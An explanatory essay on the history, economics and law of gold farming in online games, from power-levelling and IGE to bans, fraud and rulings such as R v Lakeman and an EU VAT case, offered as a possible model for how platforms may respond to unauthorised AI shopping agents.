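# Gold farming as a model for how platforms respond to unauthorised AI agents

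## What was gold farming?

Gold farming is the practice of earning currency or items inside an online game to sell to other players for real money. It became an industry in the early 2000s, nearly always against the games' rules, and game companies responded with bans, lawsuits, limits on trade and eventually currency sales of their own. Shops, airlines and other online services now have a related problem with AI agents that buy, sell or earn on their sites for users without the company's permission. The response to gold farming may help predict how these companies will treat AI agents, and how well they will succeed, if the two cases are alike enough. To judge that, it helps to know what gold farmers did, who paid them and who kept the money.

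An operator is the company that runs a game or platform and writes its terms of service, the contract users accept to get in. Game operators are called publishers. A bot is a program that plays a game or uses a website in place of a person, usually by following fixed rules, such as walking to a spot, attacking, picking up the coins and starting again. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with several steps for a user, such as finding a pair of shoes, comparing prices and paying.

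User permission comes from the account holder for whom the software acts, and operator permission comes from the company that runs the service. A shopper who gives an agent a password and a budget has given it user permission, but the agent still lacks operator permission if the shop's terms bar automated purchases. Gold farmers worked with only user permission long before AI agents did. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008), an early academic review of the trade, describes a service called power-levelling. The customer paid through a website and handed over a username and password, and the firm's staff played the character up to an agreed level before giving it back. The customer had agreed to this, but the game's publisher had not. In mid-2008, it cost around US$50 to take a character from level 40 to level 60 in World of Warcraft, Blizzard Entertainment's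 popular subscription game.

### Where the gold came from and who wanted it

A virtual economy is the production and trade of currency and goods inside an online game or similar service. In the games that gold farmers worked, thousands of players share one lasting world, and each controls a character who grows stronger with play. Playing also brings currency into the world. A character kills a monster, which drops a few coins and perhaps a sword, and the player sells the sword to a shopkeeper run by the game or to another player. Other players mine ore, pick herbs or brew potions for sale. The publisher could create any amount of gold at no cost, but it deliberately makes gold slow to earn because effort gives possessions their meaning. *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a 2011 study by Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist for the World Bank, calls this artificial scarcity.

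Most buyers were short of time. The World Bank study describes an invented but typical buyer, a 34-year-old with a busy job whose friends have pulled ahead of him in the game. He can no longer play alongside them because the game groups characters of similar strength. In a 2005 survey of mostly Western players, about 22% had bought currency, and surveys in Korea and China in 2009 found 24% to 25%. On a marketplace that Sony ran for its game EverQuest II, the average buyer was 34, while the average player was 25.

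Real-money trading is any exchange of game currency, items or accounts for real money outside channels the publisher allows. Some researchers also use the term for approved sales, which is one reason market estimates differ. Heeks traces the first cash deals to 1987, among players of text-based games. The trade took off a decade later with the game Ultima Online and eBay, and at first the sellers were players with a surplus. Around 2001 and 2002, traders in the United States began hiring cheaper workers in Mexico and East Asia, while Korean internet cafés became farms for local customers. The number of farms probably rose from dozens to thousands after late 2003.

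### How a sale ran

Around 2010 a player with $100 to spend would search for "world of warcraft gold", pick a site and pay through PayPal. The World Bank researchers traced such an order, estimating the amounts from a survey and interviews. PayPal kept $2. The retailer, a Chinese company with close to 500 staff, checked the order for fraud and then looked in its own game accounts for gold on the buyer's server, since each server is a copy of the game world with its own stock of gold. It had none, so it posted the order on its Chinese-language site for suppliers at $68 and kept $30. The owner of a ten-person studio in suburban Changsha delivered the gold to a game account the retailer had named, and the retailer sent it to the buyer by in-game mail. The worker who had earned the gold got about $23, leaving the studio $45 for other costs and profit.

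Some orders also passed through wholesalers, who held stock against swings in demand or speculated on the price. Retailers took a large cut without producing any gold, but finding customers was expensive. A click on a search advertisement for "wow gold" could cost $6 to $8, so retailers often lost money on the first sale and relied on repeat orders. In *China's New Gold Farm*, a photo report on a small family-run farm outside Beijing, Gilmore (2010) gives the middleman an even larger cut, as much as 75% of a US$15 order for 1,000 gold. Heeks estimated that half typically went to the broker, a third to the farm and a sixth to the workers. Where these accounts give the worker's share of a brokered sale, it ranges from about 14% to 23%.

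A gold seller is a business that buys, holds and resells farmed currency. The largest early one was IGE (Internet Gaming Entertainment). Brock Pierce founded it in 2001 and drew much of its stock from Chinese farms, according to Mother Jones (2016). IGE benefited from a publisher's attempt at enforcement. According to an article in Game Developer, a ban on EverQuest sales on eBay only moved the trade to other sites, including IGE. Heeks describes how IGE then bought competing brokers and the fan websites where players swapped tips, including Thottbot, the most popular one for World of Warcraft. The sites gave it a place to advertise and some leverage over publishers. By 2006 IGE reportedly had more than 400 staff, claimed "tens of thousands" of suppliers and took in about US$9 million a month. Goldman Sachs invested US$60 million that year.

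IGE's reported revenue fell quickly, to US$3–4 million a month in 2007, amid claims that it had not paid suppliers. Farms had begun to sell through their own websites, without a broker. IGE, which also faced a class action by a World of Warcraft player, sold its marketplace to a former competitor and renamed itself Affinity Media. According to Mother Jones, the board replaced Pierce with Stephen Bannon in June 2007. Bannon had helped bring in the Goldman money and later ran Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

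*Amended Complaint Against IGE Founder Brock Pierce Alleges Underhanded Dealing, Exploited Gold* (Duranske, 2008) summarises a co-founder's lawsuit. The complaint alleges that the dealer who took over IGE's trading arm planned to sell currency duplicated through software bugs, which costs nothing to make and so undercuts any farmer. It also puts Goldman's valuation of IGE at US$220 million at one point. Duranske warns that this is one side's story.

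### Farmers, merchants, bankers and bots

Gold farms divided work much as other small firms do. Heeks quotes a Chinese owner with 20 staff who had three people researching the fastest ways to earn, three good English speakers on marketing, and the rest in four teams, each led by a strong player. The game characters also had separate jobs. Hunters killed monsters, gatherers collected materials, bankers stored the proceeds or carried them to a trading spot, and dealers met the customer.

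Larger groups assigned these jobs to separate sets of accounts. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2017), a study of server logs from the Korean publisher NCSoft's game Aion, describes an industrial group as one that runs many bots in three sub-groups: farmers collect items, merchants turn the items into money, and bankers hold the money. Although the paper does not make this point, the farming accounts behave most suspiciously and hold the least, so the group loses little stored gold when one is banned. The logs also showed that money from stolen player accounts ended up with such groups.

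It is hard to tell how far bots had replaced people. In 2008 Heeks found widespread accusations of bot use but little data, along with one claim that Chinese labour was cheaper than automation. Three years later an industry expert told the World Bank researchers that bot farms produced 50% of the currency retailers sold, manual farms produced 30%, and hackers stole the remaining 20%. That is one person's guess, but it is plausible because a bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff of a manual one. People still did the power-levelling, because bots of the time could not do it in the popular games.

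### How many farmers, and how much money?

Nobody has ever counted the world's gold farmers. Heeks based his 2008 estimates on press reports, remote interviews and blog posts, and warned that some of it might be badly wrong. He put the minimum at 150,000 workers worldwide but thought 400,000 more likely, with 80–85% of them in China. The estimates he collected for China alone ranged from 100,000 to 500,000. Pay averaged about US$145 a month across reports from 2004 to 2007, with individual reports ranging from US$40 to US$250. Visitors to the farms usually found people working twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week.

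Heeks's best guess was that the gold farming market was worth US$500 million a year. He thought it unlikely to be under US$200 million and quite possibly over US$1 billion. The low figure comes from multiplying 20 million subscribers by roughly US$10 each. A payroll of 150,000 workers at US$145 a month, doubled to cover overheads, comes to about US$520 million a year. The same calculation with 400,000 workers, the number Heeks preferred, gives US$1.4 billion. He did not adopt the higher figure because most of his data dated from 2005 and 2006, and gold prices had collapsed since.

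The World Bank study estimated the market at US$3.0 billion for 2009 by multiplying the number of paying players by the share who bought and by what each buyer spent. The calculation appears to contain an error. For Europe, North America and Japan, the study lists 30 million players, 22% of them buyers, at US$369 each. That makes about US$2.4 billion, but the total includes only US$578 million, which is the result of using the spending rate for developing countries (US$87.50). With the listed rate, the market comes to nearly US$4.9 billion. However, the US$369 rate was a Korean figure applied to the West, where the older survey data in Heeks imply about US$45 a year per buyer. The apparent error may therefore have brought the published total closer to the true figure.

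The later estimate of jobs is lower. The 2011 press release for the study, from the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC, gives a figure of more than 100,000 people earning a living from online games and small paid web tasks combined. Much of the data on the trade comes from Western coverage of Chinese farms. *Amateur gold farming* reports a criticism by the researchers Bonnie Nardi and Yong Ming Kow that this coverage relied on stereotypes of Third World poverty. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographies of gold farming* project found that China dominated the trade in currency and items, but that most ready-made characters came from elsewhere.

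### One farmer's month

The best surviving financial accounts are for a Beijing farm of ten workers and a manager in 2005–06. Heeks reprints them from a writer who gave no source. Each worker made 200 World of Warcraft gold in a twelve-hour shift, and gold sold for US$17 per 100. The table shows the figures for one worker over 30 shifts, with half going to the broker, which Heeks gives as the typical share. The second column uses his mid-2008 price of about US$2 per 100 and a rate of 100 gold an hour, which players' guides then described as easy, and assumes that running costs had not changed. The number of bans and the US$40 in the line for a banned account are invented for illustration.

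| Per worker, per month | 2005–06 | Mid-2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold per hour | about 17 | 100 |
| Gold in 30 shifts | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Players pay | $1,020 | $720 |
| Broker's half | −$510 | −$360 |
| Worker's wage | −$120 | −$120 |
| Food, rent, manager, connection, power, game subscription | −$159 | −$159 |
| Replacing one banned account (illustrative) | −$40 | −$40 |
| Left for the farm's owner | $191 | $41 |

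In 2005–06, a worker took six hours to earn 100 gold and got US$2 plus meals for it, while the player paid US$17. The owner's margin depended heavily on the price. Another 2005 report gives a price to players of US$10 per 100 gold, at which the Beijing farm would have made about US$21 per worker before any ban. By 2008 the price had fallen by nearly nine-tenths, and the farm stayed profitable only because output had risen sixfold. A second banned account each month would have wiped out the remaining profit, unless the owner sold directly to players and kept the broker's half.

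### Farmers in 2026

Gold farming continued after IGE. *Pay-to-Win Power* (Zheng, 2026) reports interviews with four Chinese participants who work the North American servers of World of Warcraft Classic, a re-release of the game's early version. One owns a studio with five employees, one works in a studio, one farms alone while also running a hardware shop, and one handles customer service at a trading company with more than 20 staff. Four people from one game cannot represent an industry, and the study excludes anyone who uses scripts, but the trade the participants describe resembles the earlier one. The large company farms little itself and passes orders to solo farmers for a commission. The small studio sells directly to Chinese players on one server, where it has over 200 customers, and takes its prices from the big trading websites. Buyers pay through WeChat, Alipay or PayPal, and the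 farmer hands over the gold in the game.

Pay has risen a good deal. The studio worker reported earning US$480–950 a month, and the studio owner and the solo farmer about US$1,300 each. Zheng compares this with a national average wage of US$500, but the source cited is a report on residents' income, which would normally include people without jobs, so the comparison probably overstates how well farming pays relative to other work. The owner's employees bring their own laptops and pay their own living costs.

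Most of the risk falls on small operators. The studio owner recently lost six accounts in one ban, and once lost US$230 to a customer who took the gold and logged off without paying. Large trading companies also lose accounts, because they advertise in the game through throwaway low-level characters that publishers easily ban, but they accept this as part of doing business. They do not usually farm gold themselves, so the solo farmers who supply them bear the risk of being banned for farming. Bots also hurt the farmers by working without rest and pushing down the price of gold. All three farmers said they routinely report suspected bots to the game's administrators.

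## Why did game publishers forbid it?

Publishers mostly ignored the trade at first. According to Heeks, most of them rewrote their terms of service after 2003 to ban real-money trading by name and claim the rights to everything in the game, and serious enforcement began around 2005. They said farming caused inflation, crowded out ordinary players, brought spam, theft and payment fraud, and let people buy what others had worked for. They talked less about the legal trouble that could follow if game currency counted as money, or the income that went to outside sellers.

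### Does farming raise prices?

Players and publishers both blamed gold farmers for inflation. In *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, Jagex, the British publisher of RuneScape, made this case through Kevin, a long-time player who was presumably invented. Kevin complains of "rampant inflation" caused by farmers who put billions of coins into the game every day.

Gold enters a game when the game pays players, through coins dropped by monsters, quest rewards or sales to shopkeepers. It leaves through sinks, such as repair bills, auction fees and purchases from shopkeepers. A sale between two players creates no gold.

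Suppose a server has 1,000 players, who each day earn 100 gold apiece from the game and lose 2% of the gold they hold to sinks. The total settles at 5 million, where the daily loss equals the 100,000 earned. If bots then earn another 50,000 a day from monsters nobody else was killing, and their owners sell the gold to players who spend it, the total climbs towards 7.5 million, reaching 6.25 million in about five weeks. If players spend at the same pace and the supply of goods stays the same, prices level off 50% higher.

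The outcome depends on what the bots do. This table uses invented numbers. The price level is the gold in circulation divided by the goods on sale, scaled to 100 before the bots arrive.

| What the bots do | New gold per day | Gold in circulation | Goods sold per day | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bots) | 100,000 | 5.0m | 10,000 | 100 |
| Kill monsters nobody else was killing | 150,000 | 7.5m | 10,000 | 150 |
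| Kill monsters that players would have killed | 100,000 | 5.0m | 10,000 | 100 |
| Gather extra ore and sell it to players | 100,000 | 5.0m | 15,000 | 67 |
| Kill extra monsters and gather extra ore | 150,000 | 7.5m | 15,000 | 100 |

Ordinary players can lose out even when prices are stable. When the bots take monsters that players would have killed, prices stay the same but players' earnings fall by half. The publisher could also cancel the inflation in the second row by raising the sinks from 2% to 3% a day. A player who buys no gold would then hold about 3,300 instead of 5,000, which is the same loss of purchasing power as a 50% price rise. Players with goods to sell to the gold buyers would avoid this loss.

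The price records do not show general inflation. Heeks (2010), in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading*, found falling prices in the space game EVE Online between October 2005 and June 2007, and in an early study of EverQuest. A basket of RuneScape goods cost 5% more in November 2009 than in September 2006. Its price fell until late 2007, while farmers were probably more active, and rose after Jagex made farming harder. That fits the ore row of the table, but player numbers and game rules also changed over those years, and Heeks thinks the publisher's changes affect prices far more than farmers do.

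Final Fantasy XI gives some support to the other side. Its publisher, Square Enix, was deleting thousands of accounts almost every month, along with billions in game currency. *Virtual Economies, Virtual Experiments* (2007), an anonymous review by someone who evidently knew the game, describes prices that kept dropping, buyers who held off to wait for cheaper goods, and fixed fees that all but the richest players struggled to pay. If that account is right, farmers had been keeping prices up, and removing their gold hurt people too. The reviewer had no figures for the money supply on each server, so the link is a guess.

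### Crowding, spam and theft

The best evidence of crowding comes from CCP, the publisher of EVE Online, which banned a little over 6,200 paying accounts on a single day in June 2009. GM Grimmi (2009) reported the results for the company in *Unholy Rage*. The accounts made up about 2% of the total, but the processing load per user fell by about 30%. Asteroid belts that bots had stripped were full again, and ordinary players returned to mining. The price of one common implant, an item that improves a character, nearly doubled because farmers had been supplying it, but most other prices hardly moved. CCP had an incentive to present the operation as a success, but it had decided what to measure beforehand and it published the unfavourable implant figure.

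Elsewhere the evidence is mostly complaints from players, who said farmers occupied the best spots or took monsters that others were already fighting. Some farmers admitted killing other players to keep them away. Spam was more visible. GamesRadar's 2009 report *All that glitters* describes gold sellers arranging dead characters to spell web addresses in World of Warcraft's Stormwind City.

Fraud did the clearest damage. Brad Wilcox, who ran customer service at Sony Online Entertainment, described two kinds in Engadget's *SOE hires crime fighting gnomes to fend off credit card worms* (2009). Farmers opened accounts with stolen cards, so a grandmother in Wisconsin might ring to ask about a $15,000 bill for a game she had never heard of. They also opened accounts with their own customers' cards, and Wilcox's team would find a loyal player's valid account and 15 others registered to the same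 card.

Nosy Gamer (2017), a blog, argues that farmers are most tempted by account theft and card fraud when a game launches, because they have not yet built up any stock. In EVE the problem lasted long after launch. Some years after the 2009 bans, CCP said that most of the currency on black-market sites came from players' hijacked accounts, according to Kotaku Australia. Imperium News, an EVE news site, reported CCP's count of 1,882 bans in part of one month, including 896 involving hijacking and 253 involving selling currency.

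The ban on trading may cause some of the fraud. Cheated buyers can hardly complain to the publisher, and honest businesses have reason to stay out of the market. When Sony allowed trading on some servers, the economist Edward Castronova said activity was about the same but with "a lot less fraud", according to GamesIndustry.biz.

### Is it wrong to buy gold?

Many players would object to gold buying even without bots or fraud. Adam Tuckwell of Jagex told GamesRadar that most players resent a game "where money triumphs over hard work", and quit. It is unclear how many players feel this way. Heeks cites a survey in which a third of players had no objection, a third did not care and a third were against, but it covered only 26 people. Castronova had heard of the same split from industry managers.

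A sizeable minority of the publishers' own paying customers broke the rules by buying gold. Bowling Bash's *Gold buying patterns* (2012) reports that 14% of more than 2,800 World of Warcraft players surveyed in 2010 had ever bought gold, and a 2004 survey of 793 Lineage II players put the share at 31%. The 2005 survey that found 22% also asked about spending, and Yee's *Buying Gold* gives an average total of $135 per buyer.

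Buyers defended the practice by saying they lacked time. Yee (2006) quotes a 29-year-old man who paid IGE $25 so that he could go back to fighting other players instead of spending countless hours "working" in the game. Heeks adds that such a buyer has also put in the hours, but at a job. Farmers benefited too. Field research in China found that most had previously been unemployed or in worse jobs, and that many liked the work, although some found it deadly dull and others were upset by racist abuse from American players.

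### Adding up the costs

Buyers and farmers trade only when both expect to gain, so the economic case for a ban depends on the harm to everyone else. Castronova (2006) tried to estimate that harm in *A cost‐benefit analysis of real‐money trade*. He treats the trade as a negative externality, meaning harm to people outside the deal, and compares it to a game of Monopoly in which some players spoil the game for the rest by selling each other properties for real dollars.

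Castronova worked out how gold selling affects demand for subscriptions. A player who would pay $25 a month for a game that costs $15 gets $10 of value for free, which economists call consumer surplus. If gold selling makes the game worth only $20 to that player, half the surplus disappears, and a player who valued the game at $17 may cancel. Castronova weighed these losses to players and the publisher against the gains to gold sellers and buyers. *Virtual Economies, Virtual Experiments* reports that the best level of trade was above zero but below the actual level.

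The paper estimates the harm at several million dollars a year for every 100,000 users. Heeks quotes a figure from it of $1.50 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year for 100,000 users, so the estimates seem to cover a range. Even the lower one is large. If only the third of players who opposed the trade were harmed, each would have to lose $4.50 a month, or 30% of a $15 subscription. Averaged over all players, the harm is $18 a year each, against roughly $10 of spending on gold in Heeks's low market estimate. On those numbers, even if gold cost nothing to farm, the trade would break even only if buyers valued the gold at nearly twice what they paid. On Sony's official marketplace, however, spending averaged about $46 per player, so the same harm would be much smaller relative to spending.

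Castronova simulated the size of the effects and said the industry would have to supply more data before anyone could trust a dollar figure. Heeks also disputes the assumptions. Someone can want gold selling banned on principle without having been harmed by it, and players may blame farmers for bots that other ordinary players run. Enforcement can make a game worse, as RuneScape players complained after Jagex restricted trade. And a ban takes income from poor workers to please richer players, which a calculation limited to the game's customers and companies would miss. GameSpot describes Castronova as a long-standing opponent of such trade who felt that it ruined the purity of play.

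The evidence that gold farming caused some harm seems strong, at least for fraud and bots. The dollar figure is little more than an illustration, and it cannot show whether a total ban is better than a partial one. Castronova's own result suggests that a partial ban is better.

### Protecting players or protecting income

The evidence for a legal motive is mainly in the contracts. Under World of Warcraft's terms, players had no title to anything in the game and Blizzard did not recognise sales outside it. That makes it easier for the company to argue that it owes players nothing when it deletes their accounts. Governments also take an interest in game currency when it has cash value. South Korea banned the sale of game currency for money in 2007, after a scandal over arcade slot machines that paid out tickets, which people traded for cash. Heeks notes that the ban may not have been aimed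 at online games.

Whether gold selling costs a publisher money depends on how the publisher charges players. Under a subscription, farmers pay fees like anyone else, and a bored player who can buy gold may stay subscribed longer. The 6,200 accounts that CCP banned would have brought in about $93,000 a month at $15 each, if their payment cards were valid. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2011) concluded from a model and market data that real-money trading benefits operators, but their definition includes official markets, so the result does not show that publishers gain from farmers. Publishers also spend money dealing with farmers. Disputes over item sales took up 40% of Sony's customer service time before the company opened its own marketplace.

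In a free game that makes its money by selling items, farmed items compete with the publisher's own sales. Sulake, which ran the virtual world Habbo Hotel, at one time prohibited players from trading while it sold virtual items itself. CCP was open about both motives. In the same post that reported the bans, GM Grimmi urged players to buy PLEX, a subscription token sold for real money that they could exchange for game currency, so that their money would go into "making EVE greater rather than ruining it".

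The right response depends on the motive. A publisher that mainly wants to protect players from fraud, spam and crowding can go after thieves and bots, and has little reason to pursue someone who farms by hand and delivers what was paid for. One that mainly wants the income will tend to shut out honest sellers too, then open an official channel that takes a share. Fairness is harder to satisfy, because a player who objects to bought wealth will also object when the publisher sells it. Sony responded by allowing cash trading only on separate servers, which Sony's Scott Hartsman described in Allakhazam's *Scott Hartsman Interview Regarding the Station Exchange* as giving the traders "a playground of their own".

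Jagex's 2007 trade limits are better evidence of a publisher acting against its short-term income. In *A Word About Our Updates*, Jagex told players that bots and gold sellers had "seriously threatened" RuneScape and that the company would certainly not gain money or members from the change. Jagex could still have been protecting its long-term income, since a game full of bots may lose subscribers later. But the limits annoyed paying players, and at the time Jagex did not sell in-game currency itself.

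## Does anyone but the publisher own game currency?

When a publisher bans a gold farmer, it usually takes the gold as well. The publisher might have to return the gold or pay for it if it was the farmer's property, but if the farmer only had permission to use it, the publisher can withdraw that permission and owes nothing. Courts in the United States, China, South Korea, the Netherlands and England have ruled in disputes over game currency or other virtual possessions, and the EU's highest court has ruled on how to tax RuneScape gold. Players have generally won protection against thieves but very little against publishers.

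### Licence or labour

Publishers rely on a licence, which is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. The appendix to the Court of Appeal's *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), an English judgment on stolen RuneScape gold, reprints the terms that Jagex, the game's publisher, required players to accept in 2018. Players could use the game for personal, non-commercial purposes, and Jagex could revoke the permission at any time. Virtual currency was "not your own private property" but "a measurement of the extent of your license". Jagex could cap it, delete it from the accounts of players who broke the rules, or abolish it.

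Richard Bartle, who co-wrote the first multi-user text game, made the practical case for publisher ownership in *Pitfalls of Virtual Property* (2004). A publisher has to keep changing its game, and nearly every change makes somebody's possessions worth less. If monsters start dropping a rare sword twice as often, for example, the swords players already have lose value. If players legally owned their possessions, they could sue over that loss, and might even try to stop the publisher from closing a game that no longer makes money.

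On the other side, Greg Lastowka and Dan Hunter found in *The Laws of the Virtual Worlds* (2004) that the standard philosophical justifications for private property fit virtual possessions about as well as ordinary ones. The best known comes from John Locke, who argued that people come to own unowned things by working on them. A player who spends a hundred hours mining ore has done the work, but the ore was never unowned. The player mined it on the publisher's servers, after agreeing that it would stay the publisher's property. Defenders of players reply that nobody negotiates these contracts, so clicking "accept" is poor evidence of a fair bargain.

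Players also argue that they own gold because people pay real money for it. But a price only shows that buyers want something and expect to receive it. Airline miles also sell on grey markets, although airlines' terms usually say that the miles belong to the airline.

In *Virtual Property* (2005), Joshua Fairfield argued that the law should treat some computer code as property and not let the operator's contract settle everything. This code behaves like a physical object because only one person can use it at a time, it stays in place when that person logs off, and other people can interact with it.

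Unlike a contract, a property right binds even people who never agreed to it. A thief who empties a player's account has usually made no agreement with that player, so the player needs something like a property right to have a claim against the thief. The player's agreement with the publisher, however, already covers who may delete what. A court can therefore protect the gold from the thief and still let the publisher wipe the account. Most of the rulings fit that pattern.

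### Early rulings in China, the United States and South Korea

One of the first court wins for a player came in Beijing in December 2003. Li Hongchen had spent two years and about 10,000 yuan collecting virtual weapons in the game Red Moon when a hacker stole them. The operator, Arctic Ice, would not tell Li who the thief was, and argued that the weapons were only data with no value outside the game. The Chaoyang District Court blamed flaws in the operator's security and ordered Arctic Ice to restore the weapons. But Li had broken no rules, so the case does not help a player whose items the operator removed as a punishment.

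Chinese courts also punished people for stealing game items. In 2006 an appeal court in Guangzhou upheld a 5,000 yuan fine on Yan Yifan, who had taken players' items while working for the publisher NetEase and sold them. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, mentions "online virtual property" but defers to other laws on it and does not say who owns a game item.

The best-known American case is *Bragg v. Linden Lab* (2007). Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, bought and sold land in Second Life, a virtual world whose operator, Linden Lab, advertised that users could own land there. In 2006 Linden concluded that Bragg had bought a parcel for $300 by exploiting a flaw in its auction system. It froze his account and kept the rest of his land and currency too.

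Bragg sued, and Linden asked the federal court in Philadelphia to send the dispute to private arbitration, as its terms required. The judge refused because the arbitration clause was unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. Users had to accept the terms or stay out, and Linden could freeze their accounts over a grievance while they had to go through costly arbitration in San Francisco to pursue one. The two sides settled later that year on confidential terms, so no court decided whether Bragg had owned the land. The case shows that a court may refuse to enforce part of an operator's terms. It is weaker support for the claim that players own game gold, because Linden had promised its users ownership and game publishers had said the opposite.

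In South Korea the dispute was over whether selling game currency was a crime. The 2007 ban that followed the arcade gambling scandal covered currency won by betting or chance or obtained through abnormal use of a game. Prosecutors charged two men who had bought Aden, the currency of NCSoft's game Lineage, and resold it at a profit. The Supreme Court upheld their acquittal at the end of 2009. The courts reasoned that players earn Aden mainly through time and effort, so it did not count as gambling winnings.

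That sounds like the labour argument, but it protected the men only from prosecution, and NCSoft could still close their accounts under its terms. In 2012 the government tightened the decree that lists which currency people may not trade. It covers currency made with unauthorised programs, by hacking, through someone else's identity or as a business. A player in Korea can therefore sell some spare Aden without committing a crime, but the owner of a bot farm cannot, and neither, probably, can the owner of a commercial farm where people play by hand.

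### A robbery in the Netherlands

Players have the strongest record in theft cases. In a Dutch case, attackers used violence and threats to make a 13-year-old boy transfer a RuneScape amulet and mask from his account. One of them appealed his theft conviction, arguing in effect that there had been nothing to steal, but the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the appeal in January 2012. According to the Court of Appeal, which considered the case in *Lakeman*, the Dutch judges thought it obvious that the items belonged to the boy, because they had an existence of their own and were worth money inside and outside the game. It did not matter that Jagex remained their owner, because the Dutch law of theft also protects possession.

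### R v Lakeman

Andrew Lakeman, a content developer at Jagex, had no authority to enter players' accounts. Prosecutors said that in 2018 he got into 68 Old School RuneScape accounts by hacking or by using the credentials of staff who help players recover their passwords. He sold about 705 billion gold pieces from those accounts for Bitcoin and ordinary money.

Jagex put the stolen gold's real-world trading value at £543,123, which is a black-market price. Jagex sells bonds, which players can swap with each other for gold. A £6 bond then fetched as much gold as £2.70 bought from an unauthorised seller, so buying the same amount of gold through bonds would have cost about £1.2 million. Having an official price also makes it harder to accept the statement in Jagex's contract that its currency has no monetary value.

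The charges included theft, unauthorised computer access and money laundering, and most of them depended on the theft. The defence argued that gold pieces were not property, so nobody could steal them.

The judge at Cambridge Crown Court agreed. He began with a civil-law test from 1965, under which property must be definable, identifiable by other people, transferable and reasonably lasting. Gold pieces met all four conditions. But he also required the gold to be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with another's. He thought it was not, because every piece was identical, the supply was infinite, and a new player could grow rich without taking anything from existing players.

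For much the same reason, he thought the gold was closer to pure information, which English law does not treat as property that can be stolen. The rule goes back to *Oxford v Moss* (1979), in which a student took an exam paper, read it and put it back. The student had not stolen the paper because he meant to return it, and the court held that the questions were not property.

Prosecutors appealed, and in January 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The court took pure information to mean knowledge. The student who read the exam questions still knew them after leaving the university, but a player whose gold goes to someone else no longer has it. The judges also distinguished the gold from the code behind it. Anyone who copied the data that records a player's balance would have a useless file, because the gold exists and works only inside Jagex's game.

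They answered the point about infinite supply by comparing gold to paper clips. A manufacturer can make an unlimited number of identical paper clips, and each one is still property. New players can earn more gold, but they cannot use the gold that a particular player holds.

The defence also argued that the gold could not be property because Jagex could delete it at any time. The court replied that the Bank of England can withdraw banknotes and that a melting ice lolly is still property. The banknote comparison is not very convincing, because the Bank exchanges old notes for new ones of the same value and Jagex promises no such exchange. But the court needed only a small degree of permanence, and the ice lolly example is enough to support that.

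Jagex's ban on selling gold for money did not help the defence either. Illegally held drugs are property for the purposes of theft, so a dealer who takes another dealer's drugs can be guilty of theft even though the trade is banned. By the same reasoning, a hacker who emptied a gold farmer's account would probably be guilty of theft, even if Jagex would have deleted the gold on discovering where it came from.

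The wider ground for the decision was the wording of the Theft Act 1968, which covers money and all other property, including "other intangible property". The judges read this as covering anything people would ordinarily describe as stolen, unless there is a good reason to exclude it. They therefore did not need to settle what counts as property in civil law, although they added that the gold would also pass the civil tests. The Act treats property as belonging to anyone who has possession or control of it, so the gold could belong both to the player using it and to Jagex, which kept the record on its servers.

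The court relied on the gold having a price and its holder being able to lose it, not on the labour spent earning it. The facts would not have suited an argument from labour. The 68 accounts lost an average of about 10 billion pieces each. At the judgment's rough rate of 13 million pieces for 15 hours of play, earning that much would have taken nearly 12,000 hours per account. Much of the gold probably came from trading or from quicker methods than ordinary tasks.

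Lakeman tried to appeal again, but on 8 June 2026 three UK Supreme Court justices refused permission because the application raised no arguable point of law (*Permission to Appeal*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent, so the Supreme Court has not endorsed the reasoning, but the earlier decision stands and criminal courts in England and Wales will follow it. Lakeman then pleaded guilty. On 3 September, Lakeman received a three-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, and 150 hours of unpaid work, according to GamesRadar+'s *Court sentences disgraced Old School RuneScape dev who stole players' gold*. Investigators found that Lakeman had banked more than £364,829 from cryptocurrency dealers.

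Prosecutors could already punish the break-in without treating the gold as property. SC Magazine's *UK man pleads guilty to hacking RuneScape accounts, selling virtual items* describes Steven Burrell, who broke into 105 accounts, made about $4,500 and received a community sentence for unauthorised computer access. In Lakeman's case, the Court of Appeal thought this offence missed the main wrong, which was taking the gold and turning it into money. That offence also wouldn't cover someone like the Dutch attackers, who did no hacking.

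### Taxing the gold seller

The EU ruling concerned the tax bill of Žaidimų valiuta, a Lithuanian company that bought RuneScape gold and resold it at a higher price through third-party platforms, in breach of Jagex's terms. The tax authority demanded €46,688 in value added tax (VAT) for 2021 to 2023, according to KPMG's *EU* (2026). At Lithuania's standard rate of 21%, that implies sales of roughly €220,000 to €270,000.

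The company compared its gold to Bitcoin. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice had exempted the exchange of Bitcoin for ordinary money from VAT, because people accepted Bitcoin in place of legal tender and it had no purpose except payment. As a fallback, the company argued that gold was a kind of voucher. It also argued that it should pay tax only on its margin, the difference between its buying and selling prices.

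The court rejected the first two arguments on 5 March 2026. *The ECJ has ruled that the sale of gold coins* (2026), a statement from Lithuania's Tax Disputes Commission, which had referred the case, gives the date. Gold was useful only inside the game, so it was not a currency like Bitcoin. It was not a voucher either, because a voucher gives access to a later service, and a player spending gold on armour is already using the service. The company therefore owed VAT on the full price of each sale.

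A business that resells gold keeps much more of each sale if VAT applies only to its margin rather than to the full price. The retailer in the World Bank's example kept $30 of a $100 order after paying $68 for the gold. Suppose it had been in Lithuania and had bought from a private player, who charges no VAT. If the $100 includes 21% VAT, the tax on the full price is $17.36, and the retailer keeps $12.64 before staff and advertising. Tax on the $32 margin alone would be $5.55, leaving $24.45. At the search-advertising prices of the time, a retailer taxed on the full price could afford only one or two clicks per sale.

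The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had suggested treating such gold like second-hand goods, whose dealers can pay tax on their margin, but the judges did not take up the idea. In a commentary in Wolters Kluwer's *The Contents of Highlights & Insights on European Taxation, Issue 5, 2026*, Philippe Gamito argues that this puts professional traders at a disadvantage to private sellers and will push the trade towards intermediaries and platforms outside the EU.

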